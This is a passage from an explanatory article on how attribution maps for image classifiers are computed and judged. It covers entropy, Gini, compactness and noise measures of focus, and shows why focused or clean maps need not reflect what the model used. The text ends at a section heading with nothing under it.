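# Entropy and Smoothness as Criteria for Good Attribution Maps

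## What do focus and stability ask of an attribution map?

An attribution map is a list of scores for how much each feature of an input contributed to a model's output. When the input is an image, the features are its pixels and the scores form a picture, so the map is also called a saliency map or heatmap. The explanation function is the rule that assigns a map to each input, for a fixed model and method. Researchers compute these maps because a neural network produces an output without a readable explanation of how it was computed.

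Focus and stability often come up in discussions of what makes an attribution map good. Focus means that the scores are concentrated on a few relevant features, with little noise elsewhere. Stability means that nearly identical inputs receive nearly identical maps.

Suppose a digit classifier correctly labels an image of a handwritten 3. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (Samek, Binder and colleagues, 2015) shows three possible maps for an image like this. A random map scatters its scores over the whole picture and carries no information. A whole-digit map marks all the pixels of the 3 and only those. It looks tidy but does not explain the classification, because those pixels alone do not separate a 3 from an 8 or a 9. The relevance map marks the horizontal bar of the 3 and the gap on its left, where an 8 would have a stroke. The gap is blank paper,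 but it belongs in the map because the missing stroke is strong evidence for a 3.

Samek and colleagues used the example to ask what makes a heatmap good, a question they believed nobody had raised before. They answered partly that a map should be "as sparse and non-random as possible", but they treated this as an auxiliary criterion and put more weight on a test that involves the classifier.

### How the common methods compute a map

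Write $x$ for the input, $x_i$ for its $i$-th feature and $S_c(x)$ for the score that the network gives to class $c$.

The **input gradient** is the oldest and simplest of the methods that matter here. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from a linear model, $S_c(x) = w^T x + b$, where the size of the weight $w_i$ shows how much pixel $i$ matters. A deep network is not linear, but close to a given image a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the derivatives of the score:

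$$M_i(x) = \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

Simonyan and colleagues took the absolute value of the gradient at each pixel and, for colour images, kept the largest value among the colour channels. Computing the whole map takes one backward pass through the network.

**Gradient times input** multiplies each derivative by the value of the feature:

$$x_i \cdot \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

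In a linear model, the product of a feature's value and its gradient is exactly what the feature adds to the score. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) point out in *SmoothGrad* that if the image format codes black as 0, this product is 0 for every black pixel, so a map for a black ball on a white background can never highlight the ball.

Both methods depend on the slope at the input, which can be zero even for a feature that matters. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a one-variable example, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The function rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At $x = 2$, the gradient and gradient times input are both zero, although only $x$ could have changed the output.

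**Integrated Gradients**, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed in response, adds up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline input $x'$ (for images, typically a black one) to the actual input:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c(x' + \alpha (x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the toy example, with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 along the first half of the line and 0 along the second, so the average slope is one half. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives the feature a score of 1, the full change in the output. In general, the scores sum to the change in output, $S_c(x) - S_c(x')$, a property called completeness.

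**Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP)**, which Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, introduced, does not need gradients. It starts with the output score and hands it back layer by layer, keeping the total constant, so that each unit receives a share in proportion to what it contributed. If $z_{ij}$ is the activation of unit $i$ times the weight of its connection to unit $j$ in the next layer, a common form of the rule is

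$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j} + \epsilon\, \mathrm{sign}\left(\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}\right)} R_j$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by a number close to zero, but it also removes a little of the total. LRP is related to the gradient methods, since on a ReLU network without bias terms this rule reduces to gradient times input, as Sarpong and Commey note in their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026).

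**Grad-CAM**, from *Grad-CAM* (2016) by Selvaraju and colleagues, applies to convolutional networks, which turn an image into a stack of smaller grids called feature maps. The method stops at the last convolutional layer instead of going back to the pixels. It averages the gradient over each feature map $A^k$, which has $Z$ positions, uses the average as a weight, and keeps the positive part of the weighted sum:

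$$L = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\right), \qquad \alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{u,v} \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{uv}}$$

Stretching the result to the size of the image gives a coarse map of regions.

**SmoothGrad** averages the maps of $n$ noisy copies of the input:

$$\hat{M}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} M(x + \varepsilon_k), \qquad \varepsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

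Here $M$ is usually the input gradient, but it can be any gradient-based map. The original formula averages the gradients with their signs. Sarpong and Commey write the method with absolute values inside the average, which gives a different quantity because positive and negative gradients no longer cancel.

### Why nobody simply checks the map

These methods give different results. In the chapter *Saliency Maps* of his textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Molnar applies three of them to VGG-16, an image classifier with 1,000 classes. The classifier labels a photograph of a dog guarding a book "greyhound" with a probability of 35%. The input gradient and SmoothGrad highlight the dog and some areas around the book, while Grad-CAM highlights only the area of the book.

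The Grad-CAM map may be wrong, or the network may have used the book in some way. If it did, a map that showed this would be more useful than one that matched a viewer's expectations. Molnar concludes that explanations have no ground truth to compare them with. Smilkov and colleagues faced the same problem with visual noise. The scattered bright pixels in a gradient map could be an artefact of the method or could be central to the network's decision, and a viewer can't tell which by looking at the map.

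Comparing a map with human annotations does not show whether it agrees with the model. One can draw a box around the object and measure how much of the total score falls inside, but Sundararajan and colleagues describe an image of a cabbage butterfly on a leaf where Integrated Gradients also highlights the leaf. If the network treats the leaf as evidence of a butterfly, a map confined to the box would be worse. Agreement with what people find convincing is usually called plausibility, which is distinct from agreement with the model.

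The right answer can also depend on the question, even when every detail of the model is available. Sarpong and Commey work through $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ at the point $(1, 1)$. With the baseline $(0, 0)$, Integrated Gradients gives each feature one half. With the baseline $(1, 0)$, it gives everything to the second feature. Both results correctly account for a change in output, but they measure that change from different baselines.

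Sarpong and Commey describe a protocol by Bastings and colleagues that plants a known shortcut in the training text, confirms that the trained model uses it, and then checks whether an attribution method ranks the shortcut words near the top. This gives researchers something close to a true attribution, but only for models prepared in this way. The true attribution for an ordinary network is unknown, so researchers use properties they can compute without it.

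### What the two criteria require

Focus is a property of a single map. A map has high focus, or equivalently low attribution entropy, if a few features hold most of the total absolute score. The relevance map of the 3 has high focus, and the random map has low focus. Focus is appealing because a reader can do much more with a map that picks out two regions than with one that marks everything faintly.

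Stability requires an attribution map to stay nearly the same when the image changes by an amount too small to notice. If the map for the 3 highlights the bar and the gap before such a change and some other part of the digit after it, at least one of the maps is a poor guide to how the network treats images of this kind, unless the network's behaviour also changed between the two images. Sarpong and Commey list this requirement among the axioms for attribution methods as continuity, together with a stricter version that limits how fast the map may change.

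Neither focus nor stability implies the other. A method could produce a focused map for every image and still highlight different pixels after the slightest disturbance. A method that gave every pixel the same score would be perfectly stable but have no focus.

### Three things called smooth

The word "smooth" causes a good deal of confusion in this literature, because writers use it for three separate properties.

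Spatial smoothness means that neighbouring pixels in a map have similar scores. People usually mean this when they call a map clean. Grad-CAM almost guarantees it by stretching a small grid over a large image. Spatial smoothness is distinct from focus. Shuffling a map's scores among its pixels turns a compact region into speckle but doesn't change the attribution entropy.

Stability is smoothness of the explanation function, so measuring it requires comparing the maps of different inputs. Blurring every map would improve spatial smoothness without guaranteeing stability, because a blurred patch can still move from one corner to another when the input changes slightly.

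Curvature is a property of the model, not of any map. It measures how fast the model's gradient changes as the input changes. If the map is the input gradient, curvature measures how fast the map itself changes, so low curvature is nearly the same as stability. The two are less closely related for the other methods.

A linear model's gradient maps can be perfectly stable and still noisy. The model has zero curvature, so its input gradient is the same weight vector $w$ for every image. If the trained weights vary wildly from one pixel to the next, the map will look like static.

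Smilkov and colleagues keep the model and the map apart in their suggestions for further work. To get a smoother class score, they propose penalising large partial derivatives during training. To get maps with more spatial coherence, they propose a different penalty, on differences between the derivatives of neighbouring pixels. (Strictly, a penalty on the size of derivatives limits how steep the score is and not how much it curves. A steep plane has no curvature.)

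### Faithfulness and the deletion test

Faithfulness is how well an attribution map matches what the model relies on. Nobody can observe this reliance directly, so tests of faithfulness change the input and measure how the output changes. The best known, the deletion test, removes features in order of score, highest first, and records how fast the model's output falls. If the map correctly identifies the features the model depends on, the output should drop early.

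Samek and colleagues used an early version. They divided each image into regions of 9 by 9 pixels, ranked the regions by their scores in the map, and replaced the pixels of the top region with random values, then those of the next, for 100 steps, by which point 15.7% of the image was gone. With $x^{(k)}$ for the image after $k$ replacements and $L$ for the number of steps, they summarised the result as

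$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\left\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)}) \right\rangle$$

where $f$ is the classifier's score and the angle brackets stand for an average over images, 5,040 of them per data set. The initials stand for the area over the perturbation curve, and a larger value means a steeper fall. LRP had the largest values on all three data sets. Input gradients did worse, and on SUN397, a collection of scenes, they did worse than a random ordering of the regions.

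A well-known weakness of the deletion test is that an image with patches of random colour is unlike anything in the training data, and Sundararajan and colleagues object that the score may fall for that reason alone. They turned to axioms because they could not think of an empirical test that separated the effects of altering the data from the faults of the model and those of the attribution method. Later versions of the test, which plot the output against the number of deleted features, also depend on what replaces a deleted feature. Deletion results therefore provide evidence about faithfulness but do not measure it.

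Unlike focus and stability, the deletion test runs the model on altered inputs to see whether the features with high scores matter. Focus is computed from the scores in a map, and stability from two or more inputs and their maps. Both calculations depend on the model only through maps that a method has already produced, so neither can be used to tell whether the method misrepresents the model.

Focus is usually stated as the requirement that a map concentrate on few relevant features. Entropy measures how concentrated the map is, but not whether the features it highlights are relevant. The relevant features may also be numerous. Samek and colleagues observe that evidence for a class need not sit in one place, and that cluttered scenes contain evidence almost everywhere. If a network uses all of that evidence, a faithful map would have to be spread out.

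Suppose a method ignores the network and gives every image the same map, with the entire score on the top left pixel. This method is as focused and stable as possible. But a deletion test would remove that one pixel and then have no ranking for the rest, so the method should do about as well as chance.

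## How is the focus of a map measured?

Focus depends on how the total score divides among the features, so the most common measures begin by turning a map into a list of shares. Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, take the absolute value of each score and divide it by the sum of all the absolute values. With $M_i$ for the score of feature $i$ and $d$ for the number of features,

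$$p_i = \frac{|M_i|}{\sum_{j=1}^{d} |M_j|}$$

The shares add up to one, like probabilities, so their Shannon entropy measures how evenly the score spreads over the features:

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{d} p_i \ln p_i$$

This is the attribution entropy. A feature with a score of zero adds nothing to the sum. Bhatt and colleagues call the entropy the complexity of an explanation, and they want it to be low. They argue that a map that uses every feature may be faithful to the model but too difficult for a reader to understand.

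### Entropy and the Gini index on four pixels

In a four-pixel map with scores 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the large score adds 0.25 to the entropy and each small one adds 0.23, for a total of 0.94. Equal scores on all four pixels give the highest possible entropy, $\ln 4 = 1.39$, and a single non-zero score gives 0. Raising $e$ to the power of the entropy gives the number of equally scored pixels that would have the same entropy, which is easier to interpret. This number is 2.6 for the first map.

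The Gini index, which economists use for the inequality of incomes, measures how unequal the scores are. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, write it for $N$ non-negative scores sorted from smallest to largest, $v_{(1)} \le \dots \le v_{(N)}$:

$$G = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N} (2i - N - 1)\, v_{(i)}}{N \sum_{i=1}^{N} v_{(i)}}$$

With four pixels, the multipliers are −3, −1, 1 and 3. The first map gives $(-0.3 - 0.1 + 0.1 + 2.1)/4 = 0.45$. Equal scores give 0 because the terms cancel. A single non-zero score gives the maximum, which is 0.75 for four pixels and $1 - 1/N$ for $N$ pixels, so it approaches 1 as $N$ grows. The last column of the table gives histogram entropy, a different quantity explained in the next part.

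| Scores | Attribution entropy | Gini index | Histogram entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.81 |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1.39 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.81 |

Attribution entropy and the Gini index usually rank maps the same way, but not always. A map with scores of 0.56, 0.30, 0.14 and 0 is slightly more focused than the first map by its Gini index of 0.46, but slightly less focused by its entropy of 0.96.

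The two measures also respond differently to image size. The maximum entropy is $\ln d$, which is 6.66 for a digit of 28 by 28 pixels and 10.82 for a photograph of 224 by 224, so comparing entropy across image sizes requires dividing it by $\ln d$. Even after this correction, entropy depends on resolution. If every pixel of the first map becomes a block of four pixels with the same score, the Gini index stays at 0.45, but the entropy rises from 68% to 84% of its maximum.

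Averaging several maps can raise or lower the entropy. Bhatt and colleagues give the example of two maps over two features, $(-1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. Each has an entropy of 0, but their average, $(-0.5, 0.5)$, has an entropy of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, the maximum for two features. They therefore wrote two search algorithms that combine the maps of several methods while keeping the entropy low. On one handwritten digit, the best single method was DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's activation with its activation on a reference input. Its map had an entropy of 3.69, equivalent to about 40 equally scored pixels. The more successful search lowered the entropy to 3.21, equivalent to about 25 pixels.

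That search considers only weighted averages of the original maps. If all the scores were positive, no such average could have a lower entropy than the most focused map that went into it. The combined map must therefore be more focused partly because positive and negative scores cancel out at pixels that some methods counted for the output and others counted against it.

### Measuring the picture instead of the scores

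Image-processing software often includes a function called entropy that computes histogram entropy. It counts how many pixels have each grey level and takes the entropy of those proportions:

$$H_{\text{hist}} = -\sum_{\ell=0}^{255} q_\ell \log_2 q_\ell$$

Here $q_\ell$ is the fraction of pixels at grey level $\ell$, and the result lies between 0 and 8 bits. Attribution entropy depends on how much of the score each pixel holds, whereas histogram entropy depends on how many different values occur and how often.

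Histogram entropy and attribution entropy can give opposite results. A constant map has only one grey level, so its histogram entropy is 0, the lowest possible, while its attribution entropy is the highest possible. Histogram entropy is also the same for the first and third maps in the table, because each has one pixel at one level and three at another. Many real maps have a few bright pixels on an even, dark background, and both entropies are low for these maps, but a low histogram entropy alone is not evidence of focus.

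Samek and colleagues used histogram entropy, as computed by MATLAB, in their comparison of heatmaps, together with the size of the compressed image file. They reasoned that a map with only the relevant regions should compress better than one full of noise. The comparison covered input gradients, LRP and deconvolution, a method by Zeiler and Fergus that sends the output back through the network's layers to the pixels and discards negative signals on the way. The average file sizes, in kilobytes, were:

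| Data set and format | Input gradient | Deconvolution | LRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| SUN397 (scenes), PNG | 183 | 166 | 154 |
| ILSVRC2012 (mostly objects), PNG | 177 | 164 | 154 |
| MIT Places (scenes), PNG | 183 | 167 | 155 |
| SUN397, JPEG | 25 | 20 | 14 |
| ILSVRC2012, JPEG | 22 | 18 | 13 |
| MIT Places, JPEG | 25 | 20 | 14 |

LRP maps had the smallest files in both formats, and this held for almost every image. Their files were 13 to 16% smaller than those of input gradients in PNG, which stores every pixel exactly, and 41 to 44% smaller in JPEG, which discards some of the fine variation. LRP maps also had the lowest histogram entropy.

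Unlike either entropy, file size depends on where the scores are in the image. Compression exploits the similarity of neighbouring pixels, so a smooth map makes a small file even if it faintly marks half the image, and a constant map makes the smallest file. Myana and colleagues point out that a map with sharp object boundaries may compress less well than a blurred one without being noisier. File size therefore depends on both focus and spatial smoothness, and the LRP result could reflect either.

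Converting scores into an image can also change the attribution entropy. Myana and colleagues computed it from 8-bit greyscale images instead of the raw scores. For Integrated Gradients on the classifier ResNet101, they report an entropy at 99.8% of the maximum, which would mean the scores are almost perfectly even. But they also report a Gini index of 0.70, computed from a separate visualisation of the same maps, which would mean the scores are very uneven.

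The likely reason is the treatment of negative scores. If the picture shows a score of zero as mid-grey, every pixel with no attribution still receives a substantial share of the total. On four pixels, the map with a single non-zero score would have grey levels of 255, 128, 128 and 128, and its entropy would be 96% of the maximum instead of 0. Entropies from different papers are therefore comparable only if they are computed from the same kind of scores.

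### Counting the features that keep the prediction

In 2020, Nguyen and Martínez proposed effective complexity, a measure that uses the model's predictions as well as the attribution scores. It ranks the features by absolute score, holds the top $k$ at their actual values and lets the others vary. Effective complexity is the smallest $k$ for which the prediction stays, on average, within a chosen tolerance of its original value.

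Suppose a model computes $3x_1 + x_2$ from four pixels, all equal to 1, and ignores the last two. Let the pixels that are not held fixed vary evenly between 0 and 1, and allow an average change of at most 0.6 in the output. The map $(0.75, 0.25, 0, 0)$ ranks the first pixel highest. Holding that pixel fixed leaves an average change of 0.5, so the effective complexity is 1. The map $(0.25, 0, 0.75, 0)$ has the same scores in a different arrangement and ranks the third pixel highest. Holding the third pixel fixed doesn't reduce the change, so the first must be held too, and the effective complexity is 2. The attribution entropy is 0.56 for both maps.

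Effective complexity uses only the order of the scores, so it ignores how sharply they fall off. It also depends on the model as much as on the map. If a network needs evidence from the whole image, no ranking will make the effective complexity low.

The software version of effective complexity can be much cruder. Mesgari, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Compactness as a Complementary Criterion for Explanation Quality*, computed it with Quantus, a library of evaluation measures for attribution maps. Quantus counts the features whose absolute score exceeds a small threshold and does not run the model. Two of the maps they compare have effective complexities of 50,172 and 50,176. Their images have 224 by 224 pixels, a total of 50,176, so the measure counted practically every pixel in both maps. Most attribution methods give few scores of exactly zero, so a count with such a low threshold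 is almost useless for measuring focus.

### Measures that use position

Shuffling a map's pixels doesn't change its attribution entropy, histogram entropy or Gini index. For example, a map of 10 by 10 pixels might have four scores of 1 and zeros elsewhere. The four pixels could form a 2 by 2 block or sit at the corners of a square with sides of 5 pixels. The attribution entropy is 1.39 and the Gini index is 0.96 in both cases, although most viewers would see one spot in the first and four specks in the second.

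Mesgari and colleagues designed Minimum Spanning Tree Compactness (MST-C) to capture this difference. The calculation keeps the fifth of the pixels with the highest absolute scores and treats them as points. The convex hull, the smallest convex outline around all the points, shows how far they extend. The minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of lines that joins every point to the rest, shows how closely they cluster. With $A$ for the area of the hull, $|V|$ for the number of points and $L$ for the total length of the tree,

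$$\text{MST-C} = C \cdot \frac{1}{\sqrt{A}} \cdot \frac{|V|}{L}$$

where $C$ is a constant that brings the values into a convenient range. A higher value means a more compact map.

If we keep only the four scoring pixels in the toy example, the block has a hull of area 1 and a tree of length 3. The product without the constant is $4/3 = 1.33$. The scattered pixels have a hull of area 25 and a tree of length 15, so their product is 0.053, which is 25 times smaller.

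Mesgari and colleagues applied the measure to 250 photographs from PASCAL VOC 2012, a collection of everyday scenes with labelled objects. On the classifier ResNet34, Grad-CAM averaged 265 and Integrated Gradients 116. Three variants of LRP fell between 131 and 145. (The published averages fit the formula only after multiplication by a further 100, which does not affect the comparison.)

Most of Grad-CAM's lead comes from the hull. The square root of the hull's area averaged 124 pixels for Grad-CAM and 220 for Integrated Gradients, which is almost the full width of the image. The trees differed less, with lengths of 10,052 and 12,463 pixel widths. A tree connecting about 10,000 points must be at least about 10,000 pixel widths long, so Grad-CAM's points were packed nearly as tightly as possible. But when a fifth of all pixels must be kept, even scattered ones lie close together, which limits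 how much the tree can contribute to the difference between maps. The hull is much more sensitive, since a few stray pixels near the corners can stretch it over the whole image.

Grad-CAM's grid is coarse, typically only 7 by 7 cells, so the highest scores almost have to form a few solid patches, which helps explain both numbers.

An experiment with LRP on another classifier, VGG-16, supports this explanation. Mesgari and colleagues spread each unit's relevance evenly over the image region that feeds it. They did this in a growing number of the lowest layers, which made the maps progressively coarser. MST-C rose to 308 with ten layers, higher than any score Grad-CAM reached when they enlarged and shrank its maps. Judging by eye, they thought the best map came from spreading the relevance in about one layer. They acknowledge that the measure is biased towards blobs, and they have not tested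 it against users' judgements.

A fault in the attribution can also improve its MST-C score. The simplest LRP variant scored 131 on ResNet34 and 119 on VGG-16. Mesgari and colleagues trace the higher ResNet34 score to an artefact of the network's shortcut connections, which breaks the map into artificial clusters.

Strictly, MST-C measures compactness rather than focus, because it keeps the same number of pixels however the score is distributed among them. If one pixel held 99% of the score, the measure would still draw its hull around some 10,000 pixels, nearly all of which would add almost nothing to the total. In practice the two properties overlap. Mesgari and colleagues found that MST-C rises with the Gini index, with a correlation of up to 0.85 for one combination of method and model, and falls as attribution entropy rises. MST-C also separates some maps that the other measures treat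 as equal. The two maps with effective complexities of 50,172 and 50,176 had MST-C values of 161 and 125, though the near-identical counts were uninformative to begin with.

Myana and colleagues approach position from the side of noise. Their measure, the log-inverse noise variance (LINV), adapts two methods that engineers use to estimate the noise in photographs. The first version, LINV-C, passes a small filter over the map:

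$$S = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -2 & 1 \\ -2 & 4 & -2 \\ 1 & -2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

At each position it multiplies the nine scores under the filter by these weights and adds them up. The result is zero wherever the map is flat, slopes steadily or has a straight horizontal or vertical edge, so what remains is mostly irregular variation from pixel to pixel. For a map $A$ of height $H$ and width $W$, the estimated noise variance is

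$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{36\,(H-2)(W-2)} \sum_{i,j} (A * S)_{ij}^2$$

The squares of the nine weights add up to 36, so dividing by 36 gives the variance of the noise if it is independent at each pixel. LINV is $-\log_{10} \sigma^2$, so a higher value means less noise. In the toy example, the block has a LINV of 2.16 and the scattered pixels have 1.20, so the scattered pixels have nine times the noise variance.

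The second version, LINV-P, cuts the map into small patches and uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the patterns that account for most of the variation among them. It removes the strongest patterns one by one until the mean and median of the remaining variances are equal, and takes that value as the noise. The two versions give nearly the same results.

The entropy and smoothness criteria both count fine, irregular variation as noise. If a network relies on a few isolated pixels, a correct map of them will count as noisy.

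### Where the measures disagree

Myana and colleagues compared LINV with the older measures on six attribution methods and six image classifiers. The table shows the results for four of the methods on ResNet101. Guided Integrated Gradients follows a path that avoids steep gradients. IDGI (Important Direction Gradient Integration) weights features in proportion to their squared gradients at each step of the path.

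| Method | LINV-C | Attribution entropy of the picture (share of maximum) | Histogram entropy (bits) | JPEG size (share of raw size) | Gini index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 6.59 | 0.9976 | 5.94 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Guided Integrated Gradients | 7.97 | 0.9980 | 4.60 | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| IDGI | 9.43 | 0.8910 | 4.53 | 0.28 | 0.83 |
| SmoothGrad | 10.14 | 0.9968 | 6.68 | 0.49 | 0.60 |

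SmoothGrad is the worst of the four methods by three measures, with the lowest Gini index, the highest histogram entropy and the largest files, but it is the best by LINV. On the other five classifiers, IDGI has the highest LINV of the four and SmoothGrad has the second highest, so the measures still rank SmoothGrad very differently.

Attribution entropy and the Gini index also rank the methods differently here. Guided Integrated Gradients has the second-highest Gini index of the four but also the highest attribution entropy. The entropies of three of the methods differ only in the third decimal place, probably because of the grey background in the pictures, so the order of those three means little.

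IDGI shows that a map can be both concentrated and noisy. It has the highest Gini index on five of the six classifiers because it gives extremely large scores to a few isolated pixels. According to Myana and colleagues, the scores around those pixels still vary at a fine scale.

Another weakness of LINV is that it depends on the scale of the scores. Halving every score in a map raises LINV by 0.60 but doesn't change the entropies of the raw scores, the Gini index or MST-C. Dividing every score by 10,000 raises LINV by 8. Myana and colleagues note that LINV is not normalised for scale, and they describe no rescaling of the maps before they compute it. The attribution method they introduce in the same paper scores 6.7 to 10.5 units higher on LINV than the next best, and some or all of that margin could come from smaller scores instead of cleaner maps.

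The same problem affects their evidence that LINV can stand in for a test of stability. Such a test requires a million evaluations of the network, for 50 altered copies of each of 100 images and 200 steps per map, whereas LINV needs only the original maps. Across the 36 combinations of method and classifier, LINV's rank correlation with two standard measures of stability was between 0.91 and 0.93, or between 0.84 and 0.89 without their own method. But both measure the absolute change in a map, so they also improve when all the scores shrink. With a third measure, which divides the change by the size of the map, the correlation was only 0.52 to 0.55, and it fell to between 0.17 and 0.23 without their method. Much of the close agreement may therefore reflect the scale of the maps.

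Rescaling every map to a total absolute score of one would remove this dependence, but LINV still would not measure focus. On a 224 by 224 pixel map, random static over the whole image would then have a LINV of about 9.4, and a single bright pixel on an empty background would have 4.7.

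## Does a focused map show what the model used?

The usual arguments for focused maps are plausible, but they don't guarantee that a focused map shows what the model used. Supporters argue that readers can take in only a few features at once, that the evidence for an object usually occupies a small region, and that scattered scores often reflect noise.

### What readers gain

Nobody can study 50,176 pixel scores one by one, so a focused map helps readers. Mesgari and colleagues designed MST-C to measure this property, which they call legibility, and they cite research in which users seemed to prefer maps with a simple spatial layout. But they treat legibility as a precursor to understanding, and they state that their measure is unrelated to whether a map is correct.

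People can also prefer a map that teaches them nothing about the model. A better test than preference is whether the map helps people predict what the model will do. Researchers could show people a map for the photograph of the dog guarding a book and ask whether the classifier would still answer "greyhound" if someone covered the book. If focus helps, people with focused maps should answer such questions more accurately than people with diffuse maps or no map. Asking people how well they understand the model is a poor substitute. Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024) point out in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* that users tend to overestimate their understanding, which distorts the results of user studies.

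Software can also accommodate readers' limited attention by shortening the display instead of changing the attribution method. For example, it could compute a diffuse map, show only the ten highest-scoring regions, and state that they hold 30% of the total score, so that readers know how much is left out.

### When the correct map is diffuse

Suppose a model's output is the average of 100 pixels, all equal to 1. With a baseline of 0, Integrated Gradients gives each pixel a score of 0.01, which is what the pixel contributes. This map has the highest possible attribution entropy, $\ln 100 = 4.61$. A map that puts the whole score on one pixel has an entropy of 0, but removing that pixel lowers the output only from 1 to 0.99.

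An image classifier can be in the same position. If it recognises leopards by the pattern of their coats, the evidence covers the whole animal. If it recognises boats partly by the water, the evidence extends into the background, and if it adds up many weak cues, the evidence may cover the whole image. A focused map of any of these classifiers would lead a reader to expect that hiding one small region changes the prediction. But a focused map would be correct for a classifier that relies on a small watermark. The right amount of focus depends on the model, so an entropy value can't show whether a map has it.

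### Overlap with the object

Overlap with an object's outline tests the attribution method only if the model uses the object, and the network given the butterfly image may also have used the leaf. If a classifier recognises boats entirely by the water, a map that traces the boat gets a perfect overlap score even though the classifier didn't use the boat.

Mosaic benchmarks try to control where the evidence is. Fresz and colleagues arrange four photographs in a 2 by 2 grid, two from a target class and two from other classes, and compute

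$$\text{precision} = \frac{tp}{tp + fp}$$

where $tp$ is the total positive score on the target photographs and $fp$ is the total positive score on the others. The measure comes from Arias-Duart and colleagues, who call it the Focus score, although it measures where the scores are and not how concentrated they are. A map with equal scores everywhere gets 0.5. A map with its whole score on one pixel of a target photograph gets 1, even if the model ignores that pixel.

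The mosaic doesn't penalise a map for marking the water around a boat, because the whole photograph counts as the target. But it assumes that the evidence for a class lies mainly in the photographs of that class, and a photograph of a car beside a lake could also contain evidence for "boat". Fresz and colleagues describe a stricter design by Rao and colleagues, in which each photograph in the grid has its own output head. No information from the other photographs can reach that head, so any score outside its own photograph is an error.

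*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) bases its benchmark on visual question answering, where a network receives a picture and a question about it. If the question is about the colour of a cube, the cube is the relevant region, and the relevant region changes when the question is about a different object in the same picture. A method that always outlines the most prominent object would fail on many of these questions. The paper compares ten attribution methods, and some of its conclusions contradict earlier comparisons. The benchmark still rests on the assumption that the network uses the region the question is about. This assumption is safer in a controlled scene than in a photograph, because the network has fewer other ways to find the answer.

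### Clean maps that redraw the image

Scattered scores often do reflect noise in the gradient, but a method can remove the noise without getting any closer to the model's decision. The best-known example is guided backpropagation, which computes the input gradient with one change. At each ReLU, the ordinary gradient passes back only if the unit's input $a$ was positive. Guided backpropagation also requires the gradient $R$ that arrives from the layer above to be positive, so it passes on

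$$T = \mathbb{1}[a > 0]\; \mathbb{1}[R > 0]\; R$$

The resulting maps show crisp outlines on a quiet background, and they look much better than input gradients.

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, showed that guided backpropagation partly redraws the input image. Their proof starts with a small convolutional network that has random weights. At an image patch $q$, the map is proportional to

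$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} h(v_i)\, w_i\, \mathbb{1}[w_i^T q > 0]$$

where $w_i$ is the $i$-th of $N$ filters and $v_i$ is the weight that connects its response to the output. For the input gradient, $h(v) = v$. For guided backpropagation, $h(v) = \max(v, 0)$.

The indicator keeps only the filters that respond to the patch $q$. These filters point in random directions, but all lie on the same side as $q$, so on average they point towards it. Guided backpropagation adds them up with positive weights, and the sum is approximately a multiple of $q$. Repeating this for every patch gives back the original image, even though the network is random and has learned nothing. With the input gradient, about half of the weights are negative, so the filters cancel and leave noise, which is the appropriate result for such a network.

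The recovery works well because the filters are small. When each filter covers 3 by 3 pixels and three colour channels, around 1,000 filters are enough to bring the estimation error below 0.1. Even with 70,000 hidden units, a network where every unit connects to every pixel gave a worse picture than the convolutional network did with 64 filters.

In a trained network, the recovery is only partial. The filters respond to certain patterns, such as edges, so patches without those patterns drop out of the map. Nie and colleagues found that this selection hardly depends on the class, even though it makes the map look selective. For each of 10,000 images, they computed maps for two randomly chosen classes on VGG-16. The two maps differed much less for guided backpropagation than for the input gradient. They also altered a photograph of a panda very slightly, so that VGG-16 labelled it "busby",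 a tall fur hat. The input gradient changed considerably, while the guided backpropagation map stayed almost the same. This would improve guided backpropagation's score in a stability test, even though the prediction had changed.

*When Explanations Lie* (2019) extends the criticism to many other methods that modify the backward pass, and argues that these methods do not explain a network's decision faithfully. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) gives a more favourable account, in which the maps represent the input information the network used and are not scores of the inputs. It also notes that these methods have helped to detect spurious correlations. If this account is correct, the maps may still be useful, but a bright pixel does not necessarily indicate a large contribution to the output.

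### Randomising the model

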